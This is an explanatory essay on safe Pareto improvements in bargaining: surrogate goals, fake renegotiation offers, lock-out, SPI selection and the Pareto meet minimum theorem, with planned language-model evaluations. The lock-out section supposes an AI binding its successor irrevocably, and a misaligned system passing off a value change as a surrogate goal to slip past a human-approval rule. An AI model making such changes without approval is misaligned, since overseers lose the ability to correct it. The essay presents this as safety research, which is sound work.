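Suppose Bob and Alice can negotiate a payment in their dispute over his business, and the threat is fully credible. With *T* = 30 and *C* = 5, Bob pays 12.5. If he doesn't know Alice's exact costs, he may make the surrogate threat one unit cheaper for her so that she is more likely to choose it. *C* is then 4 and he pays 13, so each unit he takes off her cost adds half a unit to his payment. Baumann notes that the right disagreement point is debatable, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

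### Trusting what the other side shows

Players in a program game can read each other's programs perfectly. In practice, a party might display a renegotiation program but run a different one. In the Scheduling Game, this fake offer doesn't harm player 1 if the defaults would have clashed anyway, because player 1 would have received 0 from the clash and can't receive less than 0 after the offer.

The risk is greater if renegotiation requires disarming. Suppose both commissions in the Demand Game would have gone to war, and Aliceland stays unarmed because Bobbesia has offered to do the same. If the offer is genuine, both countries send their leaders and Aliceland gets 1 instead of −3. If it is fake, Aliceland gets −5. Disarming is therefore worthwhile if the offer is less than 2/3 likely to be fake. But a successful fake gives Bobbesia 5 instead of 1, so Aliceland has good reason to suspect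 the offer.

Even an accurate copy of the program may not be enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's players can also verify how the other's commitment would have responded to a different commitment. In the simultaneous Scheduling Game, player 2 can see from player 1's program that player 1 will insist on Slot 1 against everyone. But foreknowledge independence also depends on why player 1 chose that program, which player 2 can't learn from its text. A surrogate goal adopted before any bargaining, as in Bob's case, might be easier to verify.

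### How early commitments could rule out SPIs

Because the case for SPIs depends on conditions like these, parties' early decisions could prevent them from using SPIs later. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this lock-out and distinguishes two forms. In incentive lock-out, the parties could still carry out an SPI, but at least one no longer wants to. This could happen if a party makes its demands before adopting a surrogate goal, because the other side may then suspect that the demands are inflated.

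In implementation lock-out, a party can no longer carry out an SPI. For example, if an AI system irrevocably commits its successor to "always Slot 1", the successor cannot renegotiate. A sensible safety rule could have a similar effect. In the Center's example, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. But a system with bad values could pass off some other change as a surrogate goal, so developers would need to define the exception narrowly.

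The Center expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but not with overwhelming probability. It hopes to compile a checklist of warning signs to help developers and AI systems preserve the option to use SPIs. The checklist may not help much if parties lose that option mainly by racing to commit first, because a party that feels it must commit before its rival has little time to consult a checklist.

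### Testing current models

In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current language models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for such a commitment. The researchers also want to know whether models suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable, understand the definition, and look for relevant information before a high-stakes commitment. They plan to start with ordinary conversations, then move on to negotiations between AI agents, and then to more complex environments such as Welfare Diplomacy.

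A model may have good reason to decline an SPI, such as the risk of moral hazard or a fake offer. The Center therefore plans to count only clear failures, such as refusing an SPI because of a confused argument about the other side's incentives. It also worries that training models to avoid lock-out could make them delay commitments that would have supported an SPI.

DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) explains in more detail how to begin this work and roughly which behaviour counts as clearly bad. The agenda itself contains no failure rates. It reports anecdotal evidence that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial background material, though they help with some tasks. This is weak evidence about how the same models would bargain, because a negotiator can make a reckless commitment despite understanding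 the theory, or avoid one without knowing it.

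## Choosing between several safe Pareto improvements

Parties who all want an SPI may still want different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. The Demand Game has only one useful SPI, so they imagine giving each country a further action, DL′, which works like DL except that Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert if both leaders choose DL′. The parliaments could then replace war with either (DL, DL), which is worth 1 to each country, or (DL′, DL′), which at the game's usual payoffs is worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia. Both outcomes are better for each country than war, which is worth −3 to each, but Aliceland prefers (DL′, DL′) and Bobbesia prefers (DL, DL).

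Sometimes a principal can't tell which SPI it prefers. If one SPI mainly improves on war and another mainly improves on the other three outcomes, the better choice depends on how likely war is, which SPIs were meant to let principals avoid estimating.

### The capped split again

In the capped split, party 1 demands 66.7 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, party 2 demands 50 under Nash's, and both get 0. Suppose the parties can use a token game to replace this outcome with another. Every feasible division gives each party at least 0, so they could use any division that gives somebody a positive amount. They have to choose a division from the original feasible set, and both get 0 if they can't agree on one. This is the original bargaining problem, so Nash's solution is still 50–50 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is still 66.7–33.3.

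The probability of a collision doesn't affect these answers. If it is 10 percent, the expected gains from each replacement are a tenth of what they would be if a collision were certain, and rescaling the payoffs doesn't change either solution. This holds even if the parties disagree about the probability, because we can rescale each party's payoffs separately.

An efficient replacement can also decide the dispute that the SPI was meant to leave open. If 50–50 replaces the collision, party 2 gets its whole demand and party 1 gets what it would have got by giving way. If 66.7–33.3 replaces it, party 2 in effect gives way. Macé and colleagues give a similar example with two states that would rather hold a lottery than fight a war. One state accepts only a lottery that matches its chance of winning the war, and the other accepts only equal chances.

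### What a second failure costs

The simple renegotiation programs in the last section return to the default outcome if they propose different replacements. Parties who collide and then disagree about the replacement get 0, as they would have without an SPI, so they lose nothing by having a second chance to agree. In the mixed equilibrium of the capped split, both parties insist one time in twelve. If they played the second stage the same way, independently of the first, they would get nothing only one time in 144.

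Assuming independence is optimistic, though. If the parties clashed because each is firmly committed to its own axioms, they will probably clash again for the same reason, and then the SPI achieves nothing.

Moral hazard means that a second failure can also leave the parties worse off than if nobody had thought of SPIs. Suppose party 1 believes there is a 40 percent chance that party 2 will insist. Without an SPI, party 1 gives way, because giving way is worth 50 to it and insisting is worth 40. If party 1 expects a 66.7–33.3 division to replace any collision, it will insist. If party 2 also insists, and accepts only 50–50 as the replacement, both get 0. Without the prospect of an SPI, they would have got 50 each.

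The outcome also depends on what the programs do when they don't match. In the Demand Game, each parliament's program invades unless the other's is identical. If the programs specify different SPIs, both countries therefore invade and get −3 each, compared with 0.75 each in the symmetric mixed equilibrium of the default. The commissions could instead play the original game as usual after a mismatch, but this weakens the punishment that kept each parliament from deviating.

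Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a party can often benefit from SPIs without solving the selection problem, by accepting whatever SPI the other side demands, as long as that SPI can't be safely improved further. In the extended Demand Game, a compliant Bobbesia would get 0 instead of −3 from a war. In the capped split, however, party 1 could demand that 100–0 replace the collision, and a compliant party 2 would gain nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest that a symmetric SPI may be a focal point in a symmetric game, but the capped split isn't symmetric.

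### Accepting a set of outcomes

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* offers a partial solution that requires neither compliance nor a shared idea of fairness. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé have each renegotiation program specify a set of acceptable replacements for the default outcome. If the two sets overlap, a selection function picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. Otherwise, the default outcome stands.

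In the Scheduling Game, Slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, Slot 2 is the reverse, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Suppose the players don't meet under their default programs, so each gets 0. If each player accepts only their favourite slot as a replacement, they still don't meet. Suppose instead that player 1 accepts any outcome that gives player 2 at most 1, and player 2 accepts any outcome that gives player 1 at most 1. Slot 3 is then the best outcome that both accept. Player 1 hasn't given up the chance of a better result by also accepting Slot 3, because they would have met in Slot 1 if player 2 had accepted it.

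The players still need to use the same selection function. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé argue that choosing one is a pure coordination problem, like choosing a programming language, rather than another bargaining problem. If a function tends to favour player 1, player 2 can compensate by announcing a narrower set. The players can reach any outcome of one function under any other function, by both announcing only that outcome. They should therefore expect the same results from every function and have no reason to prefer one. This last step is plausible but not proven. A player who expects the other to announce a broad set out of habit would still want the function that favours them.

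A more serious difficulty is that adding an outcome to a set can lower a player's payoff. Suppose some opponents would agree with player 1 on a coin toss between Slot 1 and no meeting, worth 1.5 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2. If these opponents also accept Slot 3 and player 1 adds it, the selection function may pick Slot 3, and player 1 gets 1 instead of 1.5. Against opponents who accept only Slot 3, adding it raises player 1's payoff from 0 to 1. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore let each program's set depend on the other program, so that player 1 can add Slot 3 only against opponents who accept nothing else.

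### The Pareto meet minimum theorem

The Pareto meet minimum consists of each party's lowest payoff across all Pareto-efficient outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each player's lowest payoff in these outcomes is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1).

The theorem concerns a particular way of enlarging a player's set. Take the outcome that the two programs would otherwise have reached. The player adds every outcome that meets two conditions:

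- The other player gets exactly what they would have got anyway, or their Pareto meet minimum payoff if that is higher.
- The player adding the outcomes gets at least what they would have got anyway, and at least their own Pareto meet minimum payoff.

These outcomes are the player's Pareto meet projection. If the players would have failed to meet, player 1 adds the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1, which range from Slot 3 to Slot 1. Player 2 adds the corresponding outcomes from Slot 3 to Slot 2. The two projections share only the payoffs of Slot 3.

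DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé consider any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than their Pareto meet minimum payoff. They prove that if all players enlarge their sets in this way, the new programs are also a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and every player gets at least their own minimum. Each player weakly prefers the enlarged set whatever the demands in their default program, so the players don't have to agree on a particular SPI in advance.

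Besides simultaneous programs that can read each other and payoffs that everyone knows, the theorem needs three assumptions:

- The players can vary the outcomes continuously, for example with lotteries, so that the projections aren't empty.
- The selection function is transitive. If the players add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one it would have picked, its new choice is also at least as good for everyone.
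- The players are certain that nobody will punish them for renegotiating or for adding their projection. The other program may respond to the added outcomes by accepting some of them, but it makes no other change to its set.

The proof first shows that player 1 can't lose by adding the projection. If player 2's program accepts none of the added outcomes, the result stays the same. If it accepts some and the programs would have reached an agreement without them, the added outcomes are at least as good for both players as that agreement, so by transitivity the new result is too. If they wouldn't have reached one, the result moves from the default outcome to one at least as good for both. The same argument applies to player 2.

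Suppose both players have added their projections and at least one still gets less than their Pareto meet minimum payoff. Raising each such player to that minimum, and leaving any other player's payoff unchanged, gives an outcome that belongs to both projections. The enlarged sets therefore overlap at that outcome, so the programs would have agreed on an outcome that gives both players at least their minimum, which contradicts the assumption.

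### Two weak points in the argument

Player 1 offers nothing beyond the projection because a larger offer would encourage hard bargaining. If player 1 also accepted outcomes worth more than 1 to player 2, player 2 would have a reason to leave Slot 1 out of their own set to get one of those outcomes. Within the projection, player 2 gets 1 in every case, so they can't gain by leaving Slot 1 out.

But player 2 has nothing to lose by bargaining harder either. In his later agenda, DiGiovanni accepts an objection from the researcher Lukas Finnveden that the programs offer the fallback too freely. Suppose player 2 would have accepted Slot 1. If player 1 offers Slot 3 to every program that can renegotiate, player 2 can withdraw Slot 1 and hold out for something better. Player 2 still gets at least 1, while player 1 may fall from 3 to 1. Player 1 could make the offer only to programs that don't bargain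 harder because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this fix looks straightforward but has not yet confirmed that it works formally. Without it, the assumption that nobody punishes the added outcomes is hard to defend in the theorem's main example.

The other problem is that players only weakly prefer the enlarged set. By the same reasoning, player 1 would do no worse by adding Slot 1 alone. If both players added only their favourite slots, their sets wouldn't overlap and they would get 0. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé assume that indifferent players choose the larger set. This assumption matters little in the Scheduling Game, because adding Slot 3 is strictly better for player 1 if there is any chance of meeting an opponent who accepts Slot 3 but not Slot 1.

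### Why the guarantee can't be higher

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that players who have reached (1, 1) may not capture all the remaining gains by renegotiating further, even with many rounds and a strict improvement in every round. For any number of rounds in a typical bargaining problem, some beliefs satisfy the theorem's assumptions but leave the players only slightly above the Pareto meet minimum.

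In their construction, each player is optimistic about what the other will accept. Suppose player 1 is almost sure that by the last round, player 2 will accept outcomes that give player 1 up to 2.9. The efficient outcome with that payoff gives player 2 only 1.1, so player 1 sees no reason to accept anything that gives player 2 more. If player 2 has the same belief about player 1, they end up with about 1.1 each. They could have had 2 each by tossing a coin between Slots 1 and 2. More rounds don't help, because the players can make each concession as small as they like.

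### What the guarantee is worth

In the capped split, party 1's share ranges from 50 to 100 across the efficient divisions, and party 2's from 50 down to 0. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (50, 0). After a collision, party 1 is guaranteed the 50 units it would have got by giving way completely, while party 2 is guaranteed nothing and the other 50 units are wasted.

| Game | Payoffs from conflict | Pareto meet minimum | Highest possible total |
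|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 4 |
| Capped split | 0, 0 | 50, 0 | 100 |
| The same split without the cap | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 100 |
| Chicken without Concede | −9, −9 | 1, 1 | 6 |
| Demand Game with only DM and RM | −3, −3 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Full Demand Game | −3, −3 | −5, −5 | 2 |

The theorem helps a party only if conflict is worse for it than its worst efficient outcome. A collision in Chicken is much worse than swerving while the other player dares, so the guarantee is valuable there. Macé and colleagues emphasise such cases, including mutually assured destruction, where both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. In an ordinary division, a party that gets nothing from disagreement could also get nothing from an efficient agreement, so the theorem doesn't help it.

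The guarantee also depends on which outcomes we count as possible. In the full Demand Game, invading an unarmed country gives the invader 5 and the victim −5. This is efficient, because no other outcome gives the invader as much. It lowers the Pareto meet minimum to −5 for each country, which is worse than war, so the theorem adds nothing. In the capped split, if the parties ruled out every division except the two that their rules recommend and lotteries between them, the Pareto meet minimum would be (50, 33.3), which is better for party 2. But they would first have to agree on what to rule out.

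The Scheduling Game and the capped split also give players different incentives to take part. Each player in the Scheduling Game gains 1 from the guarantee and so has a reason to participate. In the capped split, Party 2 gets 0 after a collision whether or not its program accepts (50, 0), so whether it takes part depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

Party 2 may even have a reason to be known for refusing. Suppose party 1 thinks party 2 will insist with probability *q*. Without the guarantee, party 1 does better by giving way if *q* is above 1/4. With a guaranteed 50 after a collision, insisting is worth 66.7 − 16.7*q* to party 1. This is more than the 50 it gets by giving way unless party 2 is certain to insist, so party 1 would almost always insist. Party 2 would then have to choose between 33.3 and nothing. The theorem assumes the demands are fixed and doesn't rule out this kind of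 moral hazard.

### How often interests conflict in random games

We can also judge the selection problem by how often it arises. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld examined the choice between SPIs in the same 350,000 random games they used to measure how often SPIs exist. For each game and method, they treated the available SPIs as a bargaining problem. They valued each SPI at a player's average gain, assuming that all possible default outcomes were equally likely. If the players disagreed, they played the original game and gained 0.

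They counted a game as a genuine conflict only if both players could gain and their favourite SPIs differed. For these games, they calculated the most a player could gain at the other's favourite SPI and what the player would gain at the Nash solution. The last two columns of the table give these gains as percentages of the player's own maximum gain, averaged over both players.

| Method | Genuine conflicts, share of all games | Genuine conflicts, share of games where both can gain | Gain at the other's favourite | Gain at the Nash solution |
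|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lottery | 2.7% | 35% | 14% | 67% |
| Fixed lottery with payments | 5.4% | 53% | 10% | 55% |
| Token game | 3.2% | 39% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with money burning | 3.2% | 39% | 14% | 68% |
| Token game with payments | 8.3% | 63% | 9% | 62% |
| Artificial payoffs | 0.2% | 3% | 46% | 82% |
| Artificial payoffs with duplicate actions | 0.7% | 9% | 75% | 92% |
| Artificial payoffs with payments | 7.4% | 61% | 7% | 54% |

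Without payments, choosing is by far the easiest with artificial payoffs, because when both players can gain, they nearly always have the same favourite. This is probably because the principals need a complete copy of the game that is better in every outcome, and a random game seldom contains more than one. The 46 and 82 percent figures are less precise than the others because they come from only 759 games with a genuine conflict. Token games offer more improvements to choose from, and a player who accepts the other's favourite gets only about a seventh of their own maximum gain.

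The capped split falls between these cases if the parties replace only the collision. Party 1 gets half of its maximum at party 2's favourite replacement, 50–50, and party 2 gets nothing at party 1's favourite, 100–0. A party that concedes gets 25 percent of its maximum on average, whereas the average at the Nash solution is 75 percent. These averages don't show how unequal the risk is, since only party 2 can end up with nothing by conceding.

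Payments make agreement harder because they let the players shift gains from one to the other. Suppose only two SPIs are available, one giving the players gains of 6 and 4 and the other giving them 4 and 6. Under the other player's favourite, each player still gains 4, which is two thirds of their maximum. If they can also pay each other, they can divide the 10 units however they like. Each player's favourite division then leaves the other with nothing, and an equal division gives each player 5, only half of the new maximum.

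These percentages can make payments look worse than they are. In the example, an equal division still gives each player 5, and the percentage is lower only because each could now hope for 10. Payments can also reduce disagreement about fairness. When the players can freely divide a fixed gain, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give equal shares, so players committed to different solutions would agree. The danger is that players will hold out for their own favourite instead. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found very similar results when they replaced the Nash solution with the Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian or utilitarian one. On average, the players' mean gain varied by at most about 6 percentage points across the four solutions, though a mean doesn't show whether gains shifted from one player to the other.

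Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that both players know what each SPI is worth to the other, and they describe the analysis as a rough guide. In practice, an SPI's value depends on what each player privately expects to happen by default. A player could exaggerate how confident they are of winning a conflict. An SPI that mainly removes conflict would then look less valuable to them, and they could ask for a larger share of the gain.
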